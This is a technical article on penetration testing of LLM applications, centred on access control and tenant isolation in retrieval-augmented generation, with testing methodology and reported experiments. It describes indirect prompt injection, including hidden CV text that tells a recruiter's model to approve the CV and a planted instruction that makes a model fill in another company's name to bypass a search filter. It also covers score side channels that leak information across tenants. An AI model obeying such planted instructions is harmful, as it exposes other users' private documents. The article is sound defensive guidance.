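# Penetration testing of LLM applications, with the tests for isolation in retrieval-augmented generation

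## How an LLM application retrieves documents and decides who may see them

An LLM application combines a large language model with other software, such as a search index, user accounts, tools and an interface. A penetration test is an authorised attack that the application's owner commissions to find out what a real attacker could reach. Often the most valuable target is a collection of private documents. The model did not learn these documents in training, so each time a user asks a question, other software finds the relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers.

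This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as pairing a model with a separate retrieval system, so that the system's knowledge can change without retraining the model. This appealed to Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company whose regulatory filings keep changing. De Costa, Anwar and colleagues explain in *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own texts, would have captured the filings only as they stood on the day of training.

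The security problem arises because a RAG system copies text from files into its own index. A shared drive checks a user's permissions before opening a file, but the check does not automatically apply to the copy. Someone has to rebuild that check for the index.

An invented example makes this easier to follow. A contract-search assistant serves two companies, Alder and Birch. Ana works in Alder's legal team, Ben works in Alder's sales team, and Chloe works at Birch. The assistant holds three documents:

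| Document | Company | Who may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder contract | Alder | Alder's legal team |
| Alder price list | Alder | All Alder staff |
| Birch contract | Birch | Chloe |

So Ana may read both Alder documents, Ben may read only the price list, and Chloe may read only the Birch contract.

### From the source to the index

The Alder contract starts as a PDF on Alder's shared drive. A connector, software that fetches documents from a source, reads the file. A good connector also reads the file's access control list (ACL), the record of which users and groups may open it.

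The next program extracts plain text from the file, using optical character recognition for scanned pages. Most filings at Ontario Power Generation were PDFs, and de Costa and colleagues note that the quality of this extraction limits every later step, because the search cannot find a clause that the extraction garbled.

The pipeline then cuts the text into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. According to Microsoft's design guide for RAG, a chunk should ideally hold one idea. Ontario Power Generation used chunks of 500 to 800 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. At that size, a contract of 10,000 tokens becomes 13 to 20 chunks. The pipeline also gives each chunk metadata, fields that describe it. Some fields help the search, such as a title, keywords or the year of a filing. Others can record permissions, such as the company that owns the document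 and the groups that may read it.

An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, even when they share few words. Ammann, Ott and colleagues (2025) warn in *Securing RAG* that attackers can rebuild the original text from embeddings with high accuracy, and conclude that embeddings need the same protection as the documents.

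Finally the pipeline writes the text, the embedding and the metadata to the index, the store that the search will use. One chunk of the Alder contract might look like this:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Text | Either party may end this agreement by giving ninety days' written notice. |
| Embedding | 0.021, −0.114, 0.067 and so on, often for a thousand numbers or more |
| Company | Alder |
| Permitted groups | Alder legal |
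| Source | Alder contract, page 14 |

The "permitted groups" row exists only because someone built the pipeline to add it. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a customer project with many highly sensitive files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. A SharePoint file can inherit permissions from its folder, and the folder from its site. Search indexes and the retrieval layers around language models have no built-in support for this hierarchy. The engineers therefore worked out each document's effective permissions when they copied it, and stored the permitted users and groups in the index as fields that a search can filter on. They identified people by permanent ID numbers because names and email addresses change.

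Chunking adds a smaller risk because the ACL belongs to the document but the search returns chunks, so every chunk needs its own copy of the permission fields. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, this takes a separate setting when the pipeline splits documents. For sensitivity labels, one kind of permission data the service can use, Microsoft warns that without this setting the service does not filter references to individual chunks. The Alder contract could therefore have the correct label as a document while its chunks remain unprotected.

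### From the question to the answer

Suppose Ana asks the assistant how much notice Alder must give to end its supply contract. Microsoft's *Design a secure multitenant RAG inferencing solution* describes the usual steps. An identity provider (the login service) confirms who Ana is. The application sends her question, with a token that proves her identity, to an orchestrator, the program that coordinates the other parts. The orchestrator queries the index, adds the results to the prompt and sends it to the model. Ana then receives the answer.

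For the search itself, the embedding model turns Ana's question into a list of numbers, and the index looks for the chunks whose lists lie closest to it. Many systems also match keywords, which helps with names and clause numbers. de Costa and colleagues combine the two into a single score for each chunk, a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = w\,m + (1 - w)\,k$$

Here *m* measures how close the chunk is to the question in meaning, *k* measures how well their keywords match, and the weight *w* sets the balance between the two. A second model, the re-ranker, may then compare the best candidates with the question more carefully and reorder them. The orchestrator puts the top results in the prompt, along with Ana's question and the developer's standing instructions. At Ontario Power Generation the retrieved material was typically 15,000 to 25,000 tokens, so dozens of chunks could reach the model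 for one question. The user might see traces of only two or three of them in the answer.

In this simple design, the model has no direct access to the index. Other software chooses the text it receives, and the same question always fetches the same chunks, which makes faults easier to reproduce. Newer systems often let the model run its own searches. The next version of the Ontario system gave the model a search tool, and the model chose the wording, the number of results (typically five) and any metadata filters, such as the filing year. It could search again after reading the results, or fetch a whole document. This made retrieval more flexible but less repeatable.

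Who sets those filters also matters for security. A model can reasonably choose the Ontario filters, because they were there to narrow the search to the right filings. But a filter meant to keep Birch's documents away from Alder can't be relied on to protect them if the model can leave it out.

### Why a similarity search takes no account of permission

The score above depends only on the chunk and the question, not on who is asking. Ana, Ben and Chloe would therefore get identical rankings for identical questions, even with a better embedding model or re-ranker.

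For example, Chloe asks about the notice period in her own contract. Alder's notice clause uses nearly the same words as Birch's, so both score highly, and without a separate check both go into the prompt. Chloe has done nothing wrong, and she may not notice that the prompt included Alder's clause unless the answer names Alder or gives the wrong number of days.

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how often this happens. They created three tenants (customers or organisations that share an installation), for finance, engineering and legal, and gave each 100 documents with some overlap in subject. They then sent 300 questions, each from a user of one tenant and aimed at another tenant's documents. Without an authorisation check, 98 to 100 per cent of these questions retrieved at least one forbidden chunk. When they added a check at the retrieval stage, none did. The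 check took about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to answer.

This kind of search returns the closest chunks it has, so a finance user who asks for engineering documents gets them, which helps explain the 98 per cent figure. That figure measures leakage when someone deliberately looks for other people's data, not how often ordinary users come across it by accident. Deliberate searches are the relevant case for a security test because an attacker would make them. In a separate benchmark, which used artificial embeddings that made the tenants' documents look very alike, 52 per cent of queries leaked data.

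### Whose identity, and where to check it

Each request involves three kinds of identity. The user is the person who asks. The tenant is the user's organisation, here Alder or Birch. A service account is one that software uses to do its own work, and it often has far wider access than any one user. The connector needs one to read Alder's drive, and the orchestrator usually needs another to query the index.

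If the orchestrator queries the index under its own service account and does not pass on who is asking, the index receives the same identity for Ana, Ben and Chloe and cannot apply their separate permissions. Arceo and Narsing describe the same fault in tools, where an agent (a model that takes actions through software) calls a tool with the agent's credentials and the tool returns whatever the agent is allowed to read. Microsoft recommends passing the user's identity through the whole chain of requests, so that the orchestrator or the data store can identify the user.

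When a developer turns on permission filters in Azure AI Search, the service checks the application's access and the user's access separately. It first confirms that the application may read the index, which does not establish which documents Ana or Ben may see. It then compares the user's own token with the permission data on each document and leaves out the documents that do not match.

There are several places along the route where a designer can put a permission check, and they protect against different things.

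The earliest point is before a document enters the index. *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems in the Cloud*, by Chibueze and Goriola, describes a system for a manufacturing company that scanned and classified incoming documents, then redacted sensitive ones or sent them to a person for review. This removes some risks completely, but it cannot help with the Alder contract, which has to be in the index because Ana needs it.

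Designers can also separate the stores. If Alder and Birch each have their own index, a search on Alder's behalf can't return Birch chunks, provided that the orchestrator picks the right index. Chibueze and Goriola went further and separated indexes by job role, which made the system more complex. Separating indexes by tenant alone can keep companies out of each other's documents, but it doesn't restrict access between colleagues, so it doesn't keep Ben out of the Alder contract, because he and Ana share a tenant.

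The next chance to restrict access is during the search. A query-time filter is a condition on metadata that limits which chunks the search may return, for example to those that list one of Ben's groups. The filter depends on accurate, current metadata. If Alder moves Ana to another department, the index may keep her old permissions until the connector next updates them.

An application can also drop forbidden chunks after the search and before it builds the prompt. Microsoft's SharePoint engineers list this as a mistake because the data has already leaked into the application by then. Arceo and Narsing do filter at this stage, but they disagree with the engineers less than it seems, because their filter runs inside the server and after an earlier authorisation check.

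The last place to check access is the answer itself. Chibueze and Goriola checked that responses fitted the user's level of authorisation. This is a sensible extra layer but a poor main defence, because the model has already received the text and can paraphrase it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested a guard that stopped a model from copying its sources word for word. The guard reduced copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3 per cent of the hidden facts.

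Microsoft recommends putting a single programming interface in front of the data, regardless of where the access checks run. The interface should apply the rules to every request and log what it returned, and no other code should be able to query the store directly. This also makes the system easier to test, because there is only one place to look.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved chunks all reach the model as one stream of text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts them somewhere the application will read, such as a document or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*,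 a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. He argues that the flaw may never be fully fixable, because a model only predicts the next token and has no firm boundary between instructions and data.

This is a reason to keep forbidden text away from the model, even if its instructions tell it to withhold that text. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may leak anything in its prompt, and they tried 90 injection attempts against each version of their system. With the access check at the retrieval stage, none obtained another tenant's data. Without it, 56 of the 90 succeeded in one version and 72 in another. Plain questions succeeded more often, probably because a prompt full of commands makes a worse search query. The injections were hardly needed, because the ordinary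 search retrieved the forbidden chunks without them.

The protection works only if the model cannot influence the check. If Birch's assistant lets the model fill in the company name for each search, a planted instruction to write "Alder" there could be enough to bypass the check.

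## What a penetration test of an LLM application is, and its phases

The owner of the contract-search assistant may have put an access check at the retrieval stage and still not know whether it works for every user, document and kind of search. A penetration test is one way to find out. In its 2008 guide to security testing, NIST defines penetration testing as testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. Most of NIST's examples are networks and servers, but the definition also fits an LLM application.

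A penetration test has four defining features. The owner authorises it, and the owner and the tester agree its scope, which is the list of things the tester may attack. The tester pursues a goal that a real attacker might have, such as reading Birch's contract from an Alder account, and demonstrates the impact by actually getting hold of something. If every attempt fails, the record of those attempts is the result.

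The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), a guide by experienced testers, emphasizes permission and goals. Its chapter on preparation, *Pre-engagement Interactions*, tells testers not to begin until the customer has signed a permission document that states the scope. It also asks for a goal tied to the customer's business, and a list of unpatched machines doesn't count as one. Testers of LLM applications can easily mistake a technique, such as "try prompt injection", for a goal, such as "read a Birch document from an Alder account". That goal leaves the tester free to start with a plain question, which worked more often than injection in Arceo and Narsing's experiments.

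Most penetration tests, according to NIST, look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one. Suppose the assistant's search box suggests document titles from every company, and its tool for opening documents accepts any title without checking the user. Ben can find the title of the Birch contract in the suggestions and then open the contract with the tool. A reviewer who considered each weakness separately might call the suggestions a minor leak and the tool hard to abuse, because an attacker would have to guess titles.

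TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Penetrationstests* (2026), a handbook from the German IT security association, warns that "penetration test" is not a protected term and that firms of very uneven quality sell services under that name. Official definitions also vary. NIST's glossary page *penetration testing* lists seven. In one, the assessors use all available documentation, including source code, while most of the others don't mention documentation.

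### Red teaming, benchmarks, scans and audits

AI red teaming is the practice closest to penetration testing, and people often use the two names for the same work, but red teaming usually has wider aims. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) covers fairness and transparency as well as security and privacy. For example, a red team succeeds if it gets the assistant to give biased advice about suppliers, even without bypassing an access check.

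An exercise in which a low-privilege user tries to obtain another tenant's documents is harder to classify. OWASP, a community that publishes free security guidance, maintains a reference called the AI Exchange. Its testing chapter, *AI security testing*, lists this exercise under red teaming and lists cross-tenant isolation again under penetration testing. Under either heading, the exercise is a penetration test if the testers have permission and a scope, and make a serious attempt to reach the documents.

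A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models or versions. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, treats benchmarks and red teaming as separate concepts. Arceo and Narsing's 300 cross-tenant questions fall somewhere between a benchmark and a penetration test. The questions served an attacker's goal, but the researchers sent them to a system they had built to compare designs. The same questions would make up a good part of a penetration test if a tester sent them, with permission, to the real contract assistant. The tester would then investigate any odd result instead of just adding it to a score, as in a benchmark.

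An automated scan runs a list of known checks. According to NIST, a scanner looks only for the possible existence of a vulnerability, while a penetration tester exploits it to confirm that it exists. Suppose a tool sends a thousand injection prompts and flags every reply in which the model obeyed. Such a reply may be harmless if the model's prompt held no forbidden text and the model had no tools to misuse. The run can count as part of a penetration test if the tool logs in as Ben and searches each answer for an invented phrase that the tester planted in a document for Alder's legal team. A match proves that Ben reached something he shouldn't have. A fixed script will still miss any combination of faults that its programmer didn't foresee.

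In a configuration audit, the auditor reads settings, code and documents. Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, calls this examination and uses "testing" for hands-on work with the system. According to Radack, testing gives a more accurate picture of an organisation's security but is less likely to find weaknesses in policy and configuration. The two are harder to separate when the tester has the source code. She might notice that keyword searches skip the permission filter, which is an audit finding. If she then logs in as Ben, runs a keyword search and gets a clause from the Alder contract, that is a penetration test finding, and it also shows that no later check catches the mistake.

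### The published phases side by side

Several organisations have divided the work into phases. NIST uses four and PTES seven, beginning with what IBM's *Penetration testing methodologies and standards* calls the pre-engagement stage. The AI Exchange has eight steps. NIST remarks that there are many acceptable ways to group the work, and the three schemes line up fairly well against a common sequence of six phases:

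| Common phase | NIST | PTES | OWASP AI Exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Planning | Pre-engagement interactions | Define objectives and scope |
| Reconnaissance | Discovery: information gathering and scanning | Intelligence gathering | Understand the AI system |
| Threat modelling | No separate phase | Threat modelling | Identify potential threats; develop attack scenarios |
| Active testing | Discovery: vulnerability analysis; then attack | Vulnerability analysis; exploitation; post-exploitation | Test execution |
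| Analysis and reporting | Reporting, alongside all the other phases | Reporting | Risk assessment; prioritisation and risk mitigation |
| Retest | No separate phase | No separate phase; the contract sets a deadline | Validation of fixes |

The biggest difference is at the end, where the AI Exchange makes the retest a separate step. The Japan AI Safety Institute's 15-step scheme also finishes with a follow-up after improvements. PTES treats retesting mainly as a contractual matter. It recommends a fixed period for the retest after the final report, to keep the customer from delaying the retest and with it the payment.

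The work is less linear than the table makes it look. NIST draws a loop from attack back to discovery, because testers often learn something about the system from a successful attack. For example, a leaked chunk might have a source field that names a second index missing from the owner's diagram. The tester would then check that the second index is in scope before returning to reconnaissance.

### From scoping to retest

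Each phase produces something that the next one needs:

| Phase | What goes in | What the tester does | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | The owner's concerns, a description of the product, supplier contracts | Agrees targets, goals, limits and contacts with the owner | Signed permission, a scope and rules of engagement |
| Reconnaissance | The scope, test accounts, any design documents | Traces how data and identities move through the application | A map of inputs, stores, accounts and checks |
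| Threat modelling | The map and the owner's access rules | Works out who might attack what, and by which route | Ranked attack scenarios and a table of expected access |
| Active testing | The scenarios, test identities and test documents | Carries out the attacks | Evidence from successful and failed attempts |
| Analysis and reporting | The evidence | Finds causes and judges severity | Findings, recommended fixes and a list of what went untested |
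| Retest | The repaired system and the original tests | Repeats the attacks and tries close variants | Closed or reopened findings |

**Scoping.** TeleTrusT advises customers to name the target precisely. It considers "our web applications" too vague and "our online shop" much better. "Our AI" is also too vague. For the contract assistant, a useful scope would name the chat interface, the search interface behind it, the index, and the connector to Alder's shared drive. Without the connector in scope, testers could not check whether permissions reach the index correctly. The AI Exchange recommends deciding in advance which document sources and permission boundaries the test must cover, and how thoroughly. It treats an untested route into the index as a finding, because nobody has shown that route to be safe.

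PTES also suggests adding 20 per cent to the estimated time. For a retrieval system, waiting for a connector to run could easily use up this allowance.

**Reconnaissance.** On a traditional network, this phase produces lists of machines, open ports and software versions. For an LLM application, the tester also needs to know how documents get in and how questions reach them. Cobalt's *AI/LLM Methodologies*, published by a firm that sells penetration tests, starts with a review of documentation, accepted data types, connected services and public information about the model. The testers then interact with the application, study its error messages and intercept its requests. If Ana's browser sends a field containing the word "Alder" with every question, the server might rely on that field to decide which company's documents to search, so the tester would investigate it.

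For applications that use retrieval, Cobalt also asks the customer for diagrams of the vector database (an index of embeddings), the embedding model, how documents enter the system, and the access controls. The tester should check these against the live system where possible, because engineers draw the intended design, and the faults may lie on a data path that someone added later for debugging or for a second product.

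A few ordinary searches also belong here. The AI Exchange tells testers to confirm that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them. If Ana can't find the Alder contract, Ben's failure to find it is no evidence that the filter works, because the connector may never have copied the file.

**Threat modelling.** The tester uses the map to decide which attacks to try. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, suggests asking who can interact with the system, what data and tools it can reach, and how a successful attack would harm the business. The contract assistant has at least four plausible attackers. Ben might look for his own company's legal documents. Chloe might look for a competitor's contract. A lawyer who has left Alder's legal team might still have the old permissions in the index. An outsider might send Alder a document that contains instructions for the model.

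The AI Exchange separates threats from scenarios. "A user reads another company's documents" is a threat, but it is too general to test. A scenario adds an identity, a route and a result the tester can observe. For instance, Chloe asks the chat interface about notice periods, and Alder's clause is among the chunks the search returns.

To judge the results, the tester needs an authorisation matrix, a table of test identities against test documents that shows which reads must succeed and which must fail. With three users and three documents, the contract assistant has nine combinations. Four reads should succeed (Ana's two, Ben's one and Chloe's one) and the other five should fail. With 20 identities and 200 documents, there are 4,000 combinations, and each could behave differently in chat, keyword search and document preview, so the tester uses the threat model to help choose which ones to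 try first.

**Active testing, reporting and retest.** The testers then run the attacks, usually starting with document ingestion and working towards the model's answer. The report should give each attack's success rate because a model's behaviour varies between runs, as the AI Exchange points out. It should also include weaknesses that caused no immediate harm. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that attackers can use these to enable further attacks, as with the leaked document titles above.

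Srivastava recommends repeating the original attack at the retest and then trying related ones, in case the fix blocked only one version. If the developers have added the missing permission filter to keyword search, the tester should also try any other searches that share that code.

There is less agreement on how often to repeat the test. In 2008 NIST thought a yearly penetration test of an organisation's networks might be enough, given the cost and risk. Srivastava recommends testing AI systems quarterly, and also after any change to the model or its instructions. For retrieval isolation, changes to connectors, metadata fields and group structures are probably stronger reasons to retest than a new model, at least where the access check runs outside the model.

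### Where the OWASP AI Testing Guide fits

OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its AI Testing Guide on 26 November 2025. This is a separate project from the AI Exchange. It has a chapter on threat modelling and a catalogue of tests in four groups. Some summaries give the number of tests as 44, but the files that OWASP published contain 32:

| Group | Number of tests | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
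| Application | 14 | Prompt injection, sensitive data leak, embedding manipulation |
| Model | 7 | Evasion attacks, poisoned training sets |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply chain tampering, plugin boundary violations |
| Data | 5 | Training data exposure, runtime exfiltration |

The guide therefore fits the middle of the sequence. A tester can use it to model threats and choose active tests, and use PTES for scoping and contractual work. Many of the guide's tests concern bias, toxic output, hallucination or explainability, which a penetration test would normally leave out unless they helped an attacker.

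None of the 32 test titles mentions access control, permissions or tenants. The closest are the tests for sensitive data leaks and runtime exfiltration. Srivastava reasonably puts the check that users retrieve only authorised documents in the data group, but a team that picked its tests by title could overlook it. The AI Exchange explicitly calls for the same check, both against the index and through the model.

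### Does conventional testing miss these systems?

OWASP claims in its introduction to the Testing Guide that AI systems create risks that conventional security testing cannot address. Kumar, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide 2025*, makes the same claim about traditional application testing. Srivastava says more cautiously that a conventional web test alone may not be enough, and that the application and infrastructure around the model still need one.

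The strong claim holds for some of the risks on OWASP's list. A web tester's usual methods won't measure hallucination or bias, and prompt injection may never have a complete fix. But the claim is misleading about retrieval isolation. If Ben can read the Alder contract through the assistant, the application has an authorisation bug, and testers have looked for such bugs for decades. To check an ordinary web application for one, a tester logs in as Ben, opens a permitted document and changes the document number in the request to one that Ben may not read. The test of the assistant follows the same logic.

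Arceo and Narsing's results support this view, because an access check outside the model was enough to stop the leaks. However, the results come from a small experimental system. The AI Exchange attributes many failures in retrieval systems to faults in pipelines and configuration, such as permissions that never reach the index, and warns that a red team that only writes prompts will miss these faults. A specialist in jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) may therefore be less useful here than an experienced tester of access control.

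Even so, a conventional tester could get the wrong result. A search by meaning has no document number for the tester to change. The index returns only the highest-ranked chunks, so the Alder contract may be missing from Ben's results because the filter removed it or because other chunks scored higher. A tester who records a pass because the contract is missing hasn't ruled out the second cause. The model can also paraphrase a forbidden clause or leave it out of the answer, which makes a leak harder to spot. The method used in web testing still applies, but the tester also needs documents designed to rank highly and a record of what the search returned.

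The AI Exchange uses the term "penetration testing" inconsistently. Its introduction equates "pentesting" with conventional security testing, which it leaves out because other resources cover it. Its later parts on agents and retrieval each contain a section on penetration testing, with prompt injection and cross-tenant isolation in scope. These sections recommend combining conventional and AI-specific tests. This broader usage is better for an LLM application, because faults can lie in its conventional software or its AI components.

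The inconsistency can cost a buyer money, because a firm that uses the narrow meaning might test the assistant's login page thoroughly and never search the index. Cobalt sells one test for applications without retrieval and a wider one for applications with it. Only the wider test includes access control on retrieved content, so a buyer whose application uses retrieval should name that test in the order.

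### Terms of engagement

In PTES, the scope defines what to test, and the rules of engagement define how to test it. The rules ordinarily cover dates, working hours and emergency contacts, but a test of an LLM application needs several more.

**Third parties.** LLM applications often call another company's model over the internet, which sends the tester's prompts to that company's servers. PTES states that a customer can't give permission on behalf of its suppliers, so the tester should read the model provider's terms and get written consent where they require it. PTES also notes that internet providers sometimes block traffic that looks malicious. A model provider could likewise block the account that sends a batch of injection prompts, and if the live product shares that account, its users would lose the assistant too. Tests of retrieval isolation can avoid much of this risk because they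 often need only ordinary questions, and some query the index without calling the model.

Other tenants are also third parties. Suppose Alder buys the assistant from a software vendor and commissions a test of it. Alder can authorise Ben to try to reach Alder's documents, but it can't authorise anyone to search for Birch's. The vendor has to agree to that, and even then Birch may not have accepted that outsiders will read its contracts. The simplest solution is for the vendor to create two test tenants on the same installation and fill both with invented documents. PTES also calls for a direct security contact at the provider, in case the tester finds a flaw that affects other customers.

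**Real personal data.** Under PTES, testers should prove access without viewing protected data, for example with a screenshot of file permissions or a list of file names. Retrieval makes this harder because a successful search returns the text itself. Testers can avoid most of this problem by using marker documents, which are test documents that each contain a unique invented string. If the string appears in Ben's results, the tester has proof of a leak without having read anything private.

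If real text appears anyway, the rules should require the tester to stop, note the document's identifier instead of copying its contents, and call the agreed contact. The application's logs may now hold the same text in the prompt and the answer, so they need attention too. Radack recommends storing test data securely and destroying it once the organisation no longer needs it.

**Cost.** Each question to the model costs money, and the retrieved text accounts for most of the bill. If a tester sends 300 questions five times each, and each prompt contains 20,000 tokens (about the middle of the range at Ontario Power Generation), the input totals 30 million tokens, which is only $60 at an assumed price of $2 per million. The expensive tests are those that try to make the application consume resources without limit, or that start an agent on a long series of searches. Cobalt includes the first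 kind in its standard method. The rules should set a spending cap and specify whether to include these tests. PTES considers stress testing optional for a customer concerned only about confidentiality, and otherwise recommends running it on an identical copy of the live system.

**Planted content.** Testers often need to add documents, and the AI Exchange recommends adding them through the real pipeline so that the test covers every step. A planted document can then appear in a real user's answer, and any instructions it contains for the model could affect that user's work. The owner and the tester should agree on who can see each document and limit any planted instruction to something harmless, such as adding an invented word to the answer. The tester keeps a list of everything planted and checks after the test that each item is gone from the source folder, the index and the caches.

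Radack recommends using a separate copy of the system to reduce risk, which avoids most of these dangers. But the copy has to match the live product, including its permissions and configuration, according to the AI Exchange. A copy with one tenant and a single administrator account has none of the boundaries the test is meant to check.

**Access for the tester.** In a black-box test the tester starts with no inside information, and in a white-box test with full information, such as designs and source code. In a grey-box test the tester has partial information, often user accounts and some documentation. TeleTrusT avoids these labels when planning a test and asks instead what information the goal requires. That approach suits retrieval isolation, because judging the result takes information that an attacker wouldn't have. The attacks should use ordinary accounts such as Ben's and Chloe's,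 but to judge them the tester also needs the retrieval trace, a log of the chunks that the search fetched before the model answered. Without it, the tester can't tell whether the filter worked or the search fetched a forbidden chunk that the model didn't use.

If the owner also wants to know what an outsider could discover alone, testers should do that part first. In describing external and internal tests, Radack explains that once testers have inside information, they can no longer act like someone who lacks it.

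## What retrieval isolation means and what it depends on

To judge a retrieval trace, a tester has to be able to say of each chunk in it whether it should be there. Retrieval isolation is the property that the context an application fetches for a user contains only chunks that this user may read. Arceo and Narsing write it as a condition on what a search may return:

$$\{\,d \in D : \text{relevance}(q, d) > \theta \ \text{ and } \ P(u, d) = \text{permit}\,\}$$

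Here *D* is everything in the index, *q* is the question, *u* is the user and *θ* is the lowest relevance score the search accepts. *P* is the access policy, which gives "permit" or "deny" for each user and document. In their design every chunk inherits its document's owner, so *d* can be a chunk as well as a document.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each ask what notice ends the supply contract, and the search accepts scores above 0.5. With some invented scores, the condition gives these results:

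| Chunk | Relevance | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder contract, notice clause | 0.91 | Return | Withhold | Withhold |
| Birch contract, notice clause | 0.88 | Withhold | Withhold | Return |
| Alder price list, first page | 0.22 | Withhold (irrelevant) | Withhold (irrelevant) | Withhold |

Ben's correct result is empty, because the only chunk he may read has nothing to do with his question.

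Isolation concerns only the policy half of the condition. A search that returned nothing to anyone would satisfy isolation, so the authorisation matrix also needs to include reads that must succeed.

The formula leaves open which copy of the policy applies. If Ana changes department and the index still holds her old permissions, her search can comply with the index's copy but violate Alder's. The tester should use the permissions on Alder's drive, since those are the ones Alder's managers think they have set. OWASP likewise tells testers to check that access to chunks matches the source system's ACLs.

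### A stricter test: non-interference

A search can meet this condition and still tell Chloe something about Alder's files. Computer scientists have an older and more demanding property called non-interference. In the classical version, which *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (2016) restates, users with low clearance can neither observe nor deduce anything that users with high clearance have done. For a retrieval system, this means that changing a forbidden document must not change what the user sees. If *D* and *D′* are two versions of the index that differ only in documents *u* may not read, then for every question

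$$\text{Output}(q, u, D) = \text{Output}(q, u, D')$$

A model's wording varies between runs, so the equality applies to the probability of each possible output. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) defines the property this way for models whose users have different access rights, and also requires that protected data not affect when the output finishes. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves the property for an idealised system, in which two archives give the same distribution of protected outputs if the parts a user is permitted to see are identical.

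Real search engines can fail this test while their filters work correctly. Many keyword searches give a rare word more weight than a common one. A standard formula for the weight is

$$1 + \log \frac{N}{n + 1}$$

where *N* is the number of documents in the index and *n* is the number that contain the word. Suppose Chloe's contract contains an unusual project name once, and no other document among 1,000 contains it. The weight is 1 + log(1,000/2), or about 7.21. If Alder now adds a document with the same name, the weight falls to 1 + log(1,001/3), or about 6.81. Chloe's own document has dropped in score, and from that she can work out that somebody else on the system is writing about her project.

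Wang, Grubbs and colleagues, in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, confirmed this on an old version of the search engine Elasticsearch. They created two tenants, alice and bob, and filtered each one's results. When bob added a document containing a term from alice's document, the score of alice's document fell. It returned to exactly its original value when they deleted bob's document. They then attacked live services, and estimated that on GitHub an attacker could test a million candidate words against every part of the index in about a day.

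*Security limitations*, a page by Elastic, the company that makes Elasticsearch, warns that the engine computes scores without regard to the user's permissions, although it never returns forbidden documents. The risk is probably smaller for an LLM application, because a chat user rarely sees scores. But systems that combine keyword search with embeddings use these scores to choose which chunks reach the prompt, and Wang and colleagues thought that hiding the scores but still ranking by them would probably not be enough.

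Filtering after the search can also fail the stricter test. If the search fetches five chunks and the application then drops the forbidden ones, each new Birch document can push an Alder chunk out of the five. Ana sees none of Birch's documents, but she gets worse answers. Arceo and Narsing found that this loss grows as the collection grows.

Testers can reasonably decide pass or fail by the formula and add the stricter test where tenants compete with one another, as Alder and Birch might. For the stricter test, the tester edits a forbidden document, repeats the question and compares the two retrieval traces, including the scores. Comparing the model's answers would be much less reliable, because they differ from run to run even without an edit.

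### Tenants, colleagues and clauses

The same formula covers three boundaries, and a system can hold at one and fail at another.

Between tenants, the policy is simple. Each document belongs to one company, each user works for one company, and the check compares two fields. Arceo and Narsing's cross-tenant questions tested this boundary. Liu and colleagues, who surveyed 118 studies of RAG protection, cite another experiment on it, in which the database itself enforced the rule on each row. Leakage fell from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries.

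The company field can't distinguish Ana from Ben because it is the same for both. The policy now depends on groups, which overlap and change when people change teams. Some developers try to infer from the text who ought to see it. Liu and colleagues describe one such filter, which used AI to judge a user's role and was right 85 per cent of the time over 389 queries. A plain fixed filter did better. An accuracy of 85 per cent is far too low for a permission check, because an attacker can keep asking until the filter makes a mistake.

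The third boundary is inside a document. Suppose the Alder contract has an annex on fees that only the general counsel may read. Ana may then read the notice clause but not the annex, so the policy has to set access for each chunk. Arceo and Narsing's design can't do this, because every chunk inherits its document's owner. A system that supports it also has to split the text where the permission changes, or apply the narrower permission to any chunk that contains text from both sides.

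Many owners don't need this finer control. If Ana can open the whole PDF on the shared drive, the drive has no boundary inside the document for the assistant to preserve. The more common problem is that chunking separates text from its access metadata. AppSec Labs' *Retrieval, Context and Data Poisoning*, a security firm's catalogue of tests, lists this as a common way for restricted material to reach the model.

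### Leaks into the context and leaks into the answer

A context leak occurs when a forbidden chunk enters the prompt, and an answer leak occurs when forbidden information reaches the user. Either can happen without the other, and most of the difficult cases involve only one of them.

**The model receives the chunk but declines to repeat it.** Ben asks about the notice period, the trace shows Alder's notice clause, and the model replies that it can't discuss legal contracts. OWASP counts this as a retriever failure because the data has already left the trust boundary. That seems right, since the clause is now in the prompt, and perhaps in a log and on a model provider's servers, and Ben can rephrase his question. AppSec Labs lists a subtler sign of the same fault, in which the model declines to quote a document but names it.

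A better model may not reduce leakage either. *LeakDojo* (2026), a framework for measuring how RAG systems leak, links stronger instruction-following to a higher risk of leakage, and finds that methods for keeping answers faithful to the retrieved text may also raise that risk. It also finds that total leakage is close to the product of two separate effects, one from the queries that retrieve chunks from the index and one from the instructions that make the model repeat them. If a filter stops queries from retrieving any forbidden chunks, the first effect is zero for those chunks, so they should not leak however good the attacker's instructions are.

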